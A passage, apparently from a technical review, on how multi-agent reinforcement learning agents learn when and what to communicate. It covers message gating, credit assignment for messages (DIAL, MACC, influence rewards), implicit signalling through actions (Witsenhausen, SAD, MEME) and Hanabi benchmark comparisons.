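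Many recent systems make the same division with a gate, a yes-or-no output that controls whether the agent sends its message. The agent can move at every step, whether or not it sends a message. A well-known example is IC3Net (2018), which trains its gate from reward using REINFORCE.

Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, argues that this training signal is too noisy and replaces the learned gate with a fixed rule. Each agent's network produces a belief b, a probability distribution over eight categories that stand for possible states of the world. Agent i communicates with agent j only if their beliefs at the previous step differed by more than a threshold:

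D(bᵢ ‖ bⱼ) = Σₖ bᵢ(k) log [ bᵢ(k) / bⱼ(k) ] > threshold

This measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kaman tested the rule on a task in which predators with limited vision search a grid for stationary prey. CommNet, the baseline that sends messages at every step, comes from the 2016 paper by Sukhbaatar and colleagues.

| Method | Success, 10×10 grid with 5 predators | Success, 20×20 grid with 10 predators |
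|---|---|---|
| Learned gate (IC3Net) | 88.6% | 31% |
| Belief rule, threshold 0.1 | 86.4% | 28% |
| Belief rule, threshold 0.5 | 87.4% | 42% |
| Always send (CommNet) | 18% | 0% |
| Never send | 0% | 0% |

The learned gate did better on the small grid, and the belief rule did better on the large one, but only at a suitable threshold. The evidence for the rule is weak. The best of the four thresholds Kaman tried on the large grid shortened the average search by only 1.47 steps out of about 75, around one and a half standard errors with five runs per method. The one direct comparison on that grid also gives little support to the claim that learned gates are unstable. The share of steps in which agents communicated varied more during training under the belief rule with a threshold of 0.1 (a standard deviation of 0.19) than under the learned gate (0.15).

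The rule also requires an agent to know its partner's previous belief, even if the partner has sent nothing. A simulator can provide that information, but real robots would have to transmit their beliefs to find out whether they needed to communicate.

Other designs give the gate more information. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026), the gate's inputs include how much of its bandwidth budget the agent has used, recent messages, and an estimate of how much past messages improved the reward. Each message takes four bits, so an agent can track its bandwidth use by counting the messages it has sent. During training, a smooth approximation replaces the gate's yes-or-no choice so that backpropagation can adjust the gate.

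The receiver can also make the decision, as in the T-maze. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) deals with messages that arrive several steps late. A receiver predicts how much better a late message would be than no message, and how much worse it would be than one that arrived on time. It requests the message only if the predicted gain is larger than the predicted loss from the delay.

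Researchers still penalize speaking, but the timing problem from the T-maze remains. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* introduces its penalty only in the last of four training phases, after agents have learned to communicate. The agents have separate outputs for messages and moves, and one of their seven symbols is a silence token, which carries no penalty. The penalty is partly there for an experiment that tests whether agents speak up after learning that their last message was corrupted. The test would be meaningless if they spoke at every step.

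Another penalty targets the variety of messages instead of their number. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026) divide the average entropy of the messages by the team's task performance and add the result to the training loss. They report equal or better performance with more compact messages. However, their agents learn messages by backpropagation through the channel, which gives a much stronger signal than reward alone. For agents that learn from reward, an entropy penalty could work against the signalling loss of Eccles and colleagues, since a sender can minimise the entropy of its messages by sending the same symbol at every step.

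## Training messages differently from environment actions

An agent can have separate outputs for moves and messages and still learn both from one reward, as RIAL's agents do. That reward is a better guide to moves than to messages. In the two-exit problem, the sender earns the reward directly by turning the crank, but when it sends a symbol, the reward depends on what the receiver does next, and the receiver is still learning too.

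This makes it hard to tell which messages were useful, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose three scouts each send the receiver a symbol, but only one can see the exits. When the receiver finds the open exit, all three messages get the same reward. *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026) points out that a shared reward reinforces a message that contributed nothing "exactly as much as one that carried the answer". Failures also penalize the useless messages, so these effects cancel over many rounds, but they add a lot of noise in the meantime.

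The value of a message also changes whenever the receiver's policy changes. Several methods therefore train messages with a separate signal, or treat stored messages differently from stored environment actions.

### Passing the receiver's error back to the sender

DIAL, from the same 2016 paper as RIAL, connects the sender's output directly to the receiver's input during training. The message is then a real number instead of a symbol, so backpropagation can adjust the sender's network to reduce the receiver's prediction error. The receiver still learns its Q-values from reward.

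The two-exit problem shows why this helps. Suppose the sender transmits the number v when the left exit is open and −v when the right one is. On receiving m, the receiver values going left at ½ + wm and going right at ½ − wm. If the left exit is open and the receiver takes it, the reward is 1 and the prediction error is ½ − wv. One gradient step on half the squared error, with step size α, changes the two parameters by

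Δv = αw(½ − wv) and Δw = αv(½ − wv)

The step is the same whichever exit is open and whichever one the receiver picks. Even when w is 0.01, every round pushes v in the same direction. A sender that learns from reward needs about 10,000 rounds to detect that a receiver follows its symbols 51% of the time. Nothing changes if w and v are both exactly zero, but this almost never happens because networks start with random weights.

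A safe option is also less of an obstacle. Suppose the receiver normally takes the hatch and explores with ε = 0.05. It tries one of the exits in about 3% of rounds, and each of those rounds still changes v and w by the usual amount. A sender that learns from reward learns nothing from these rounds, because the receiver's exploratory choice doesn't depend on the symbol.

Foerster and colleagues make a similar argument with a game in which the reward is 1 or −1, depending on one bit that the sender sees, one bit that the receiver sees and the receiver's action. Before the agents share a code, every message has an average reward of zero, so the sender's average error is also zero. The gradient from the receiver also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so it does not average to zero.

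After training, the real number has to become a symbol. DIAL passes each message through a unit that behaves differently in the two phases:

- In training, m̂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + n)), where n is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- In execution, m̂ = 1 if m > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The noise prepares the agents for the threshold. Without it, a sender could use 0.1 for left and 0.4 for right. The receiver would get 0.52 and 0.60 and could learn to tell them apart, but the threshold would turn both into 1. With σ = 2, the value Foerster and colleagues used in most experiments, the noise is too large for the receiver to reliably detect such a small difference. The gradients from the receiver's errors push the two messages apart. At m = 6, noise of one standard deviation in either direction leaves m̂ between 0.98 and 1, so switching to the threshold changes little. When Foerster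 and colleagues removed the noise in the prisoners' riddle, the messages stayed clustered around the middle.

In the riddle with three prisoners, DIAL with a shared network found an optimal policy much faster than RIAL. With four prisoners, DIAL with a shared network did best, and DIAL without one did about as well as RIAL with one. The difference was larger in a task where two agents each see a handwritten digit and must name the other's digit after exchanging one bit per step. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn the task. These results are from 2016, so they don't settle how the two would compare under more recent training methods.

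Eccles and colleagues object that passing gradients between agents "effectively models multiple agents as a single entity". The sender's update requires the receiver's parameters and errors, which an independent agent would not have. This objection matters for robots from different manufacturers and for research on how separate learners could come to share a language. It matters less when a developer trains a whole team in a simulator, because the agents exchange only symbols once trained.

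Later versions of DIAL separate the network parameters too. *Learning to Communicate with Reinforcement Learning for an Adaptive Traffic Control System* (2021) and *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) use one network for moves and another for messages. Reward trains the first, and gradients from the receivers train the second. In the 2022 version, the message network can stay small, which makes it easier to train. According to both papers, this design suits agents that need to share observations but may not suit those that need to communicate a strategy. This is probably because the message network doesn't receive the move that the other network chooses. Adding that move as an input might help.

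### Comparing a message with its alternatives

DIAL requires a channel that gradients can pass through. In *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning*, Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2020) use binary messages, which block gradients. Their method, MACC, gives each agent one policy for environment actions and another for messages. It assigns credit to a message by comparing it with the others the agent could have sent.

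The comparison uses a critic, a network that estimates the return. MACC's critic sees the full state and everyone's moves during training, and it learns the value of moves only. The value of a message follows from that critic and the receiver's current policy. With one receiver,

Q_M(m) = Σₐ π_A(a | o′, m) Q(s′, a)

where s′ is the state when the message arrives and o′ is what the receiver then observes. The credit for a message is its value minus the average value of the messages the sender might have sent:

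A(m) = Q_M(m) − Σₘ′ π_M(m′ | h) Q_M(m′)

Suppose the left exit is open, the receiver follows symbols 60% of the time, and the sender currently picks 0 and 1 equally often. Sending 0 has a value of 0.6 and sending 1 has a value of 0.4. The average is 0.5, so their credits are +0.1 and −0.1. The sender gets +0.1 for sending 0 even in a round where the receiver goes the wrong way. MACC calculates message values from the receiver's current policy, so they update as soon as that policy changes.

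However, if the receiver ignores the symbols, every message has the same value and all credits are zero. Vanneste and colleagues therefore add an optional "social loss" for receivers, which is related to the positive-listening loss. The social loss flips each bit of an incoming message and rewards the receiver for acting differently.

The MACC experiments used tasks in which agents must move to a landmark that only another agent can identify. The baselines were COMA, which uses counterfactual credit for moves, and MADDPG, which gives each agent a critic with access to all agents' observations and actions. Rewards are negative distances, so scores closer to zero are better.

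| Task | MACC | MACC without social loss | COMA | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker, one listener | −14.10 | −13.95 | −28.17 | −25.19 |
| Two agents, each knowing the other's target | −14.56 | −14.39 | −56.03 | −37.80 |
| One speaker, three listeners | −14.01 | −21.18 | −30.51 | −37.62 |
| Speaker, go-between and listener | −23.94 | −33.74 | −33.79 | −34.21 |

Vanneste and colleagues trained each method five times and dropped the best and worst runs, so each score is the average of the other three. MACC's lead is large, but some of it may come from its separate message policy rather than from counterfactual credit. COMA had no such policy, so in the second task it had to choose among 20 pairs of a move and a message. The social loss made no real difference in the first two tasks but a large one in the last two. MACC was slower than the baselines to find a first, basic code for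 one speaker and one listener, because its credits are small until the listener starts to respond.

MACC needs every agent's policy, and the exact calculation covers every combination of the receivers' moves. Three receivers with five moves each have 125 combinations, and ten have almost ten million. An approximation that takes less computation sums over one receiver's moves at a time and samples the others'. In a game where six agents had to work out whether they had all received the same number, the exact version scored 0.98, the approximation 0.90 and plain sampling 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

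Other methods compare a message with no message. *MUTE* (2026) defines a message's value as the change in expected return when a mask replaces the message for every receiver and teammates choose their actions again. Computing this for N agents takes on the order of N(N − 1) network evaluations per round of communication, so MUTE trains another network to estimate it. *SCoUT* (2026) removes one sender's contribution from a receiver's mailbox, keeps the other messages, and uses a separate communication critic to estimate the difference in value.

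Measuring a message's value by removing it can make a useless message look valuable if the receiver is not used to blanks. And if two scouts both report the open exit, removing either report changes nothing, so both get zero credit even though the team needs one of them. Replacing a message with another that the sender might have sent avoids the problem with blanks. *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* tests credit by removal and by replacement on language models that describe different views of a scene. The listener's parameters stay frozen, so a description's value doesn't change while the speakers learn. The paper also warns against training on questions that the listener can answer without any descriptions, because the speakers then get rewards that their messages did not cause.

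Reinforcement learning methods for teams of language models still rarely assign credit to single messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, finds this the rarest kind of credit in its comparison, and only three of the methods it covers directly address how agents should communicate. A common alternative is to build a team's value out of individual values, often assuming that a higher individual value never lowers the team's. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) explains that this assumption is hard to defend for messages, because a message can help in one context and do harm in another.

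### Rewarding influence

A simpler signal pays the sender whenever its message changes what someone else does. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent one head for environment actions and another for messages. Environment reward alone trained the first. The message head learned from a weighted sum of environment reward and an influence reward:

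c = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The sum runs over the other agents. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between agent j's action probabilities given the message and those probabilities averaged over the messages it might have received.

Jaques and colleagues tested this in two games with five agents, each rewarded for the apples it collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't harvest while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if agents have picked most of those nearby. Agents with the influence reward finished with a collective reward of 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents. The standard agents had no channel, so these figures combine the effects of the channel and the influence reward. A fairer comparison is with agents that had the same channel but learned their messages from environment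 reward alone. The influence agents learned faster than these agents and were ahead for most of training in both games.

In Cleanup, the best setting trained the message head on influence alone, with zero weight on environment reward. Jaques and colleagues argue that this can work because receivers learn their moves from environment reward and have no reason to respond to useless messages. Influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that receivers responded selectively. Across 100 training set-ups per game, agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations support the argument only weakly, since a set-up that trains agents well could increase both responsiveness and reward.

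The argument also depends on receivers having already learned which messages are useful. With the receiver that follows symbols 60% of the time, if both symbols are equally common, each earns the sender an influence reward of about 0.02, whichever exit is open. MACC would give the right symbol +0.1 and the wrong one −0.1. Vanneste and colleagues likewise object that a change in a partner's behaviour need not be an improvement.

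The influence reward that Eccles and colleagues tried failed on the digit sums because the sender never gained any influence, and it did not significantly improve results in Treasure Hunt either. The most influential symbol need not depend on what the sender sees, so the reward doesn't encourage the sender to be informative or the receiver to start listening.

It is not clear why the results differ. In Cleanup and Harvest, both heads sit on shared layers, so messages may have carried some information about the sender's moves from the start. The sender in the digit task makes no moves, which could explain the failure there. But the Treasure Hunt agents also had shared layers, so this can't be the full explanation. Jaques and colleagues also note that their agents met repeatedly, so a sender with unreliable messages would lose influence over time. That might not hold for agents that meet only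 once.

### Updating old messages in stored experience

The methods above change the training signal for messages. Ahilan and Dayan instead change the receiver's stored experience, replacing old messages with ones from the sender's current policy.

Suppose the sender used 0 for left when the team stored the following episode, and now uses 1.

| | Stored episode | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
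| Step 1: sender observes | left exit open | left exit open |
| Step 1: sender transmits | 0 | 1 |
| Step 2: receiver observes | 0 | 1 |
| Step 2: receiver's move | left | left |
| Reward | 1 | 1 |

Training on the stored version would teach the receiver to go left after a 0, which now means right. Training on the relabelled version teaches it the current code. The relabelled version is as accurate as a new episode because going left would have earned a reward of 1 regardless of the symbol. When the algorithm updates the sender, it keeps the original 0 because it is estimating the value of the symbol the sender actually sent.

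The main test had a speaker guide a listener to one of five coloured landmarks. Without relabelling, teams trained with MADDPG reliably reached only about four of the five. With relabelling, they reached all five more often, and individual runs tended to jump from four to five. Ahilan and Dayan suggest that relabelling let the listener adapt to an improvement in the speaker's code before the speaker unlearned it. Giving the critic the age of each record, another way to handle outdated experience, did not help.

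Relabelling has to imitate the real channel. When the channel lost 25% of messages, relabelling helped only if it also dropped 25% of the new messages. When relabelling delivered every new message, the final result was about the same as without relabelling.

When messages pass along a chain of agents, the order in which they are replaced matters. In another task, three speakers each know one colour that is not the target's, and they pass messages down a line to a listener who must find the target among four landmarks. Replacing each message once, using the old incoming messages, brought no clear improvement. The second speaker's new message still depended on what the first speaker used to say. Replacing the messages in order from the first speaker, so that each new message was based on the updated incoming one, fixed this, and teams learned much faster.

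If messages can travel in loops, an exact correction has to start at the beginning of each episode. Ahilan and Dayan did not test loops or agents with memory. Agents with memory might announce their moves in advance, so the new messages would have to match the stored moves. Relabelling requires the senders' current policies and stored observations, so it suits central training but not fully independent learners.

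### Separate rewards and separate timescales

*Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Extremely Noisy Observations* (Kilinc and Montana, 2018) more completely separates learning to communicate from learning to act. Three agents have to reach three landmarks, but in one group of tasks only one agent sees the landmarks' true positions. The others see false positions, and no agent is told whether its view is correct. Each agent's message policy outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the agent with the highest number shares its observation with everyone.

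The message policies choose once every C steps, and the shared observation stays fixed until the next choice. They learn from the total environment reward over those C steps. The movement policies choose at every step and learn from a different reward, based on how close the agents get to the landmark positions in the shared observation, even if those positions are false. Each kind of policy has its own store of past experience.

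In effect, agents learn to follow messages before the messages are reliable. In the two-exit problem, this would mean rewarding the receiver for going to whichever exit the symbol indicates. The receiver would soon follow every symbol, and the sender could then learn from reward which symbol to send.

In the hardest of these tasks, the agent nearest the centre saw the true positions, so the agent that should share its observations changed during an episode. The agents made the best choice 88.82% of the time and did about as well as agents with a hand-written rule for sharing. Agents that always received everyone's observations failed this task completely. In a second group of tasks, each agent knew something useful to one particular partner. In the hardest of these, the agents got the whole pattern of messages right only 28.98% of the time, but 64.23% of their individual choices were correct,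 which was enough to complete the task.

The movement reward works only because Kilinc and Montana knew that messages would contain landmark positions. The agents share raw observations, so they learn whose observations to share but don't have to invent a code. None of the four baselines separates the effect of the slower message policy from the effect of the movement reward.

*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a method called MCS. Like DIAL, MCS trains messages with gradients from the receivers, which pass through both the receivers' policies and their critics. The stored experience contains observations, moves and rewards but no messages. The network recomputes messages from the stored observations at every update, so they are never out of date. Each message depends only on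 what its sender observes, so no chain of corrections is necessary.

MCS also trains a second network to predict the senders' moves from their messages, and adjusts the messages to make the moves easier to predict. This deliberately creates the correlation between messages and moves that Lowe and colleagues found in agents that were not communicating, so a high correlation would be weak evidence that MCS works. Its win rate is better evidence. MCS learned several tasks at once in a grid world, a StarCraft benchmark and a football simulator, and it beat methods without communication in most of them. Removing either the prediction network or the filter that blocks unimportant messages slowed learning or lowered the win rate. Removing both significantly lowered the win rate in every set of tasks.

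In one set of grid-world tasks, combining a fairly high weight on prediction with a strict filter caused the win rate to collapse. Zhu and colleagues recommend starting with a low weight and increasing it gradually.

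## Environment actions used as signals

Many teams have no message channel, so their agents cannot train messages separately from environment actions. They can still inform each other through implicit communication, which means passing information through those actions or their effects. Each action then serves both the task and communication, and the best action for the task may carry no information, so an agent may have to give up some reward to be understood.

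### What a signal costs

Suppose the sender in the two-exit problem has two cranks instead of symbols. It earns 1 for turning the strong crank and 0.7 for turning the weak one, whichever exit is open. The receiver hears which crank turned, picks an exit, and earns 1 if that exit is open. To signal, the sender turns the strong crank when the left exit is open and the weak one when the right exit is open. In half of the rounds, it therefore earns 0.3 less than it would by always turning the strong crank.

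| Team | Sender's average reward | Receiver's average reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender always turns the strong crank | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sender signals and receiver understands | 0.85 | 1 | 1.85 |
| Team has a free channel as well | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sender signals and receiver guesses | 0.85 | 0.5 | 1.35 |

Signalling with the cranks scores 0.35 higher than staying silent and 0.15 lower than using a channel with no penalty. It would still score higher than silence at any penalty below 1.

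Signalling is harder to start than on a cheap-talk channel, because signalling to a receiver that is still guessing lowers the team's total from 1.5 to 1.35. It raises the total only once the receiver is more than 65% likely to pick the exit that the crank stands for. A sender that learns from reward will probably settle on the strong crank before then, as with a single list of moves and messages.

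*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2021) gives a similar example. A sender with one of two equally likely messages chooses between actions worth 4, 3 and 0, and the team earns an extra ζ if the receiver guesses the message correctly. If the sender first learns to always take the action worth 4, the receiver has to guess at random, and the team averages 4 + ζ/2. The team would average 3.5 + ζ if the sender took the action worth 4 for one message and the action worth 3 for the other, which is better whenever ζ is above 1.

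Ordinary Q-learning handles this badly because the value of a signal depends on what the sender would have done in other situations. Unless the sender turns the strong crank when the left exit is open, the receiver can't infer from the weak crank that the right exit is open. Q-learning estimates an action's value in the situation where the agent takes it, and exploration changes one action at a time. Bard and colleagues describe the same difficulty in Hanabi, where trying out a hint in one situation can give a misleading estimate of the value of a whole convention.

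### Witsenhausen's problem

The classic example of an action that both changes a system and conveys information is a control problem that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968. A system starts in a random state x. One controller observes x exactly and can shift it, with a penalty that grows with the square of the shift. A second controller observes the shifted state through noise and has to cancel it, and the team incurs a further penalty equal to the square of any remaining error.

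Everything in the problem is linear, quadratic or Gaussian, and a linear strategy is optimal for a single controller facing such a problem. But according to *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010), Witsenhausen found a nonlinear strategy for two controllers that outperforms every linear one.

For example, let x have mean 0 and standard deviation 5, let the noise have standard deviation 1, and let a shift of u carry a penalty of 0.04u². If the first controller does nothing, the second controller's average squared error is 0.96. If the first controller cancels x by itself, the average penalty is 1. The best linear strategy has an average total, penalty plus squared error, of about 0.96. But if the first controller moves every positive state to +5 and every negative state to −5, the average penalty is about 0.40, and the second controller can almost always tell from its noisy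 reading which of the two values the state has. The average total is then about 0.40, less than half that of the best linear strategy.

The first controller moves the state to a value its partner can read, rather than reducing it to zero or leaving it unchanged. *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* (2010) describes this as a dual role for control actions, which reduce immediate costs and also communicate through the system to lower future ones.

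### How exploration sends false signals

When partners read an agent's moves as signals, every random exploratory move is also a false signal.

Suppose an agent has five actions and reserves one of them for a state that occurs 5% of the time. It picks at random in 20% of steps, so each action comes up by chance with probability 0.04. In the rare state, the agent takes the reserved action with probability 0.8 + 0.04 = 0.84. In any other state, it takes it with probability 0.04. A partner that sees the action and knows all of this can work out the probability of the rare state by Bayes' rule:

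0.05 × 0.84 / (0.05 × 0.84 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.042 / 0.080 ≈ 0.53

Exploration reduces the partner from certain to only about 53% sure of the state, even though the agent's code is consistent. The drop is much smaller for common states. If the state occurred half the time, the partner would be 95% sure.

An agent with separate outputs for moves and messages could explore its moves often and its messages rarely, but an agent that signals through its moves must use one exploration rate for both. One of the Hanabi agents that Bard and colleagues trained reduced its exploration to zero within the first 1,000 training steps, which kept random moves from garbling its signals but left it little chance to discover better signals.

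### Showing partners the intended move

*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) describes a way for agents to explore without making their actions less informative to partners. During training, each agent produces two actions at every step. The environment executes the first, which is sometimes random. The second is the greedy action, the one the agent currently rates highest. It doesn't affect the environment, but partners receive it as an extra input at the next step.

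A partner can therefore see both the action the agent executed and the greedy action it would have taken without exploring. In the example above, the reserved action would be the greedy one only in the rare state, so a partner that saw it there could be certain of that state. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the executed action is always the greedy one. It can fill the extra input, and the team needs no channel.

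SAD adds a channel, used only during training, that carries the agent's greedy action, which is the move it would make if it weren't exploring. The greedy action is therefore a message action during training, but the agent cannot use the channel to send anything else.

Hu and Foerster first tested SAD on a small game in which each of two players gets a private card. The first player acts, and the second sees that action before choosing its own. The players can always score 8 by ignoring their cards, but they can score 10 if the first player's action reveals its card. Independent Q-learners averaged about 9.5 points. Giving the second player the first player's greedy action as an additional input raised the average to 9.97 over 100 runs.

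Hanabi is a much harder test. The team scores one point for each card it plays correctly, up to 25, and loses all its points if it makes three mistakes. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. This is too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so a good hint has to convey more than its literal content.

Experienced players manage this with moves such as the finesse, which gets two cards played with one hint. A player gives a hint that would lead a teammate to play a card too early. The player whose turn comes in between sees the coming mistake, concludes that the hint makes sense only if they hold the missing card, and plays it first.

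The table gives each method's average score over 13 training runs. VDN, or value decomposition, trains the team on the sum of the agents' individual Q-values. SAD is the same agent with the greedy action added, so the VDN and SAD rows give the fairest comparison.

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.77 | 23.02 | 21.99 | 20.60 |
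| VDN | 23.83 | 23.71 | 23.03 | 21.18 |
| SAD | 23.87 | 23.69 | 23.27 | 22.06 |

The benefit is clear only with five players, where SAD raised the score by 0.88 points, more than three standard errors, and the share of perfect games from 2.3% to 7.2%. With two and four players, the scores differ by about one standard error, and with three players there is no gain. Clean signals appear to help, but agents must still work out which conventions to try. Hu and Foerster suggest that this may be why SAD scored well below hand-written programs in games with three or more players.

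### Coding messages in the choice between good moves

Often several actions are about equally good, so an agent can choose among them to send a message with little or no loss of reward. Sokota and colleagues based their method, MEME, on this idea. Lo and colleagues describe MEME as separating communicative from non-communicative decisions, although both end up in the same action.

MEME first trains a policy for the task alone, with no message in mind. The training maximises reward plus an entropy bonus:

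E[ Σ R(s, a) + α H(a | s) ]

A larger α makes the policy spread its choices over more moves. The sender and the receiver both get a copy of this policy.

When the sender has a message to send, MEME pairs messages with moves at each step. Suppose there are two equally likely messages and the policy goes left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time. MEME looks for a joint distribution that keeps these totals and has the lowest possible entropy, which is called a minimum-entropy coupling. One solution is:

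| | Left (60%) | Right (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Message 0 (50%) | 50% | 0% |
| Message 1 (50%) | 10% | 40% |

A sender with message 0 always goes left. A sender with message 1 goes right 80% of the time. If the receiver sees a move to the right, it knows that the message is 1. If it sees a move to the left, the probability of message 0 rises from 50% to 83%, and the next step starts from these new probabilities. Low joint entropy is the right target because

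I(m; a) = H(m) + H(a) − H(m, a)

and the first two terms are fixed, so lowering the third is the only way to make the move more informative. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, but a fast approximation comes within one bit of it.

Averaged over messages, the sender makes each move as often as the original policy did, so its expected reward is unchanged. Communicating can lower the sender's reward only in the first stage, where α may push the policy towards moves with lower reward. With the two cranks, a policy that turns each crank half the time gives the sender an expected reward of 0.85, and the coupling makes its choice fully informative, so the total is 1.85, as before. A policy that turns the strong crank 75% of the time gives the sender 0.925, but the receiver finds the exit only 75% of the time, so the total is 1.675.

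The first experiment used a 4×4 grid that the sender had to cross within eight steps. The baseline was a reinforcement learning agent whose receiver always made the best possible guess. MEME and the baseline both did well with 8 or 32 possible messages. With 128, the baseline conveyed slightly more than half of its messages correctly, while MEME remained at or near the optimum. There are only 20 shortest routes across the grid, so a sender with 128 messages has to use detours too.

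MEME also sent black-and-white images through its moves in two video games, Cartpole (256 pixels) and Pong (484 pixels). To handle so many possible messages, it coupled its moves with one small part of the image at a time. It transmitted the images without error while getting the highest possible score in both games. At most moments in Pong, several moves are probably equally good, since the paddle has to be in the right place only when the ball arrives.

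When the environment sometimes replaced the sender's move with a random one in Cartpole, the image contained errors but the score stayed perfect. In Pong, the image stayed intact but the sender lost some games, winning about 80% of games when 5% of its moves were random.

These results show how much information ordinary moves can carry, but the agents did not learn a code from reward. The receiver knows the sender's policy and the coupling procedure in advance, so the pair never faces the joint exploration problem. The receiver also makes no moves of its own and sees the sender's whole episode before guessing.

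MEME's guarantee holds only on average over messages. A sender that always had message 0 in the example above would always go left at that step, which could lower its reward and look unusual. Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness*, remove this limitation with random numbers that the sender and receiver share. In the simplest case, the policy goes left or right with equal probability, and both agents see the same coin toss. A sender with message 0 goes left on heads and right on tails, and one with message 1 does the reverse. Either way, the sender goes left half the time, so an outsider learns nothing from its moves, but the receiver can read the message because it saw the coin toss.

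Chen and Gündüz's full method works for any fixed random policy, with a receiver that sees only the resulting states, not the moves. They prove that, under mild conditions, the chance of misreading the message shrinks to zero as the episode gets longer. They intend the method mainly for marking a policy with its owner's identity, where the sender repeats one message indefinitely and a guarantee that holds only on average would not be enough.

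### Reserving some moves as symbols

The Implicit Channel Protocol (ICP) separates messages from moves in another way. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets aside a group of "scouting" actions, which reveal information and either have no effect on the state and reward or all have the same effect. In Hanabi, these are the hints. Every hint uses up one token, so the choice of hint doesn't change how many tokens are left.

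An ICP agent first chooses between its regular moves and a single option to send information. If it picks that option, a separate message policy chooses a message, and a fixed map turns the message into a scouting action. The other agents see the action and use the same map to recover the message. The agent therefore still has to choose between communicating and moving, as with the hints in the T-maze, but the message policy chooses only among messages.

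Wang and colleagues train this system in two ways. With a random map, each message corresponds to an arbitrary scouting action from the start, and the message policy learns from gradients that pass through the receivers, much as in DIAL. With a delayed map, the agents first learn to communicate over an ordinary channel. The researchers then remove the channel, translate the messages into scouting actions and continue training.

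They tested the random map on two games of their own. In one, three agents each guess a digit that only the others can see, and a hint reveals whether one segment of the digit's display is lit. All methods learned to guess correctly, but ICP needed about 8.6 steps per episode and VDN about 12.4. In the other game, four agents search a grid for goals that only their teammates can see, and ICP scored 2.17 times as much as the baselines. Some of this advantage may come from the gradients between agents, which VDN lacks, rather than from separating messages from moves.

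In four-player Hanabi, ICP scored 24.91 out of 25 and SAD scored 23.81. ICP got a perfect score in 91% of games, compared with 41% for SAD.

### What the Hanabi comparison measures

The version of ICP that scored 24.91 used a delayed map and a code from a family of puzzles in which players guess the colour of their own hats. HatBot, an earlier hand-written program for five players, shows how such a code works. A player with four cards can play or discard any one of them, which gives eight options. There are also eight kinds of hint, because the hinting player can choose any of four teammates and reveal either a colour or a rank.

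Suppose the program's rules assign the four teammates the recommendations 3, 6, 1 and 5. The player adds them to get 15, divides by 8 and gives the hint that stands for the remainder, 7. The teammate whose recommendation is 3 sees the other three teammates' hands and works out their recommendations, which add up to 12. It then looks for the number that, when added to 12, leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 8, and finds 3. Each of the other teammates does the same, so a single hint gives four players separate instructions.

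This works only if all the agents use the same map and the same adding-up scheme. ICP's designers give both to its agents. The agents' message policy comes from a centrally trained agent that could see all the cards, including its own, and from a procedure that groups situations and assigns a message to each group. SAD's agents started without a code and had to find their conventions through play.

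It is therefore fairer to compare ICP with a hand-written program that uses a similar code. Bard and colleagues report results for one called WTFWThat, whose hints convey information about every teammate's cards. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists its score when combined with search, which simulates possible continuations before each move.

| System, with four players | Source of the code | Average score | Perfect games |
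|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, average of 13 runs | learned through play | 23.27 | 29% |
| SAD, best of 13 runs | learned through play | 23.81 | 41% |
| WTFWThat | written by hand | 24.83 | 87% |
| ICP, best run | trained messages, hat code supplied | 24.91 | 91% |
| WTFWThat with search | written by hand | 24.96 | not reported |

WTFWThat, which uses no learning, scores 1.02 points higher than SAD's best run, and ICP scores only 0.08 higher than WTFWThat. Most of ICP's lead over SAD therefore probably comes from the hat code. However, WTFWThat also has hand-written rules for playing cards, so the comparison cannot isolate the code's contribution.

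The choice of baseline also favours ICP. Wang and colleagues call SAD the best available learning algorithm, but *Learned Belief Search* (2021) had already named SAD combined with search as the strongest system in self-play. Wang and colleagues do mention that WTFWThat with search scores higher. They report only their best run, from "more than three random seeds", so it is unclear how reliably training reaches 24.91.

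ICP still shows that learned moves and messages can work together through a supplied code well enough to nearly solve the game. But it provides little evidence about whether agents can discover such a code themselves, and the resulting agents could not play with a new partner who did not know the map. Off-belief learning, which Lo and colleagues used in the phone-booth maze, instead prevents such conventions.

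A further experiment suggests that ICP does not fully separate the message a hint carries from the true fact it reveals about someone's cards. Wang and colleagues kept the trained message policy, shuffled the map from messages to hints six times, and retrained only the moves. Scores varied, and some of the new maps did better than the original. The messages were the same each time, but some maps happened to pair them with hints that revealed more useful facts.

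### When moves are the better channel

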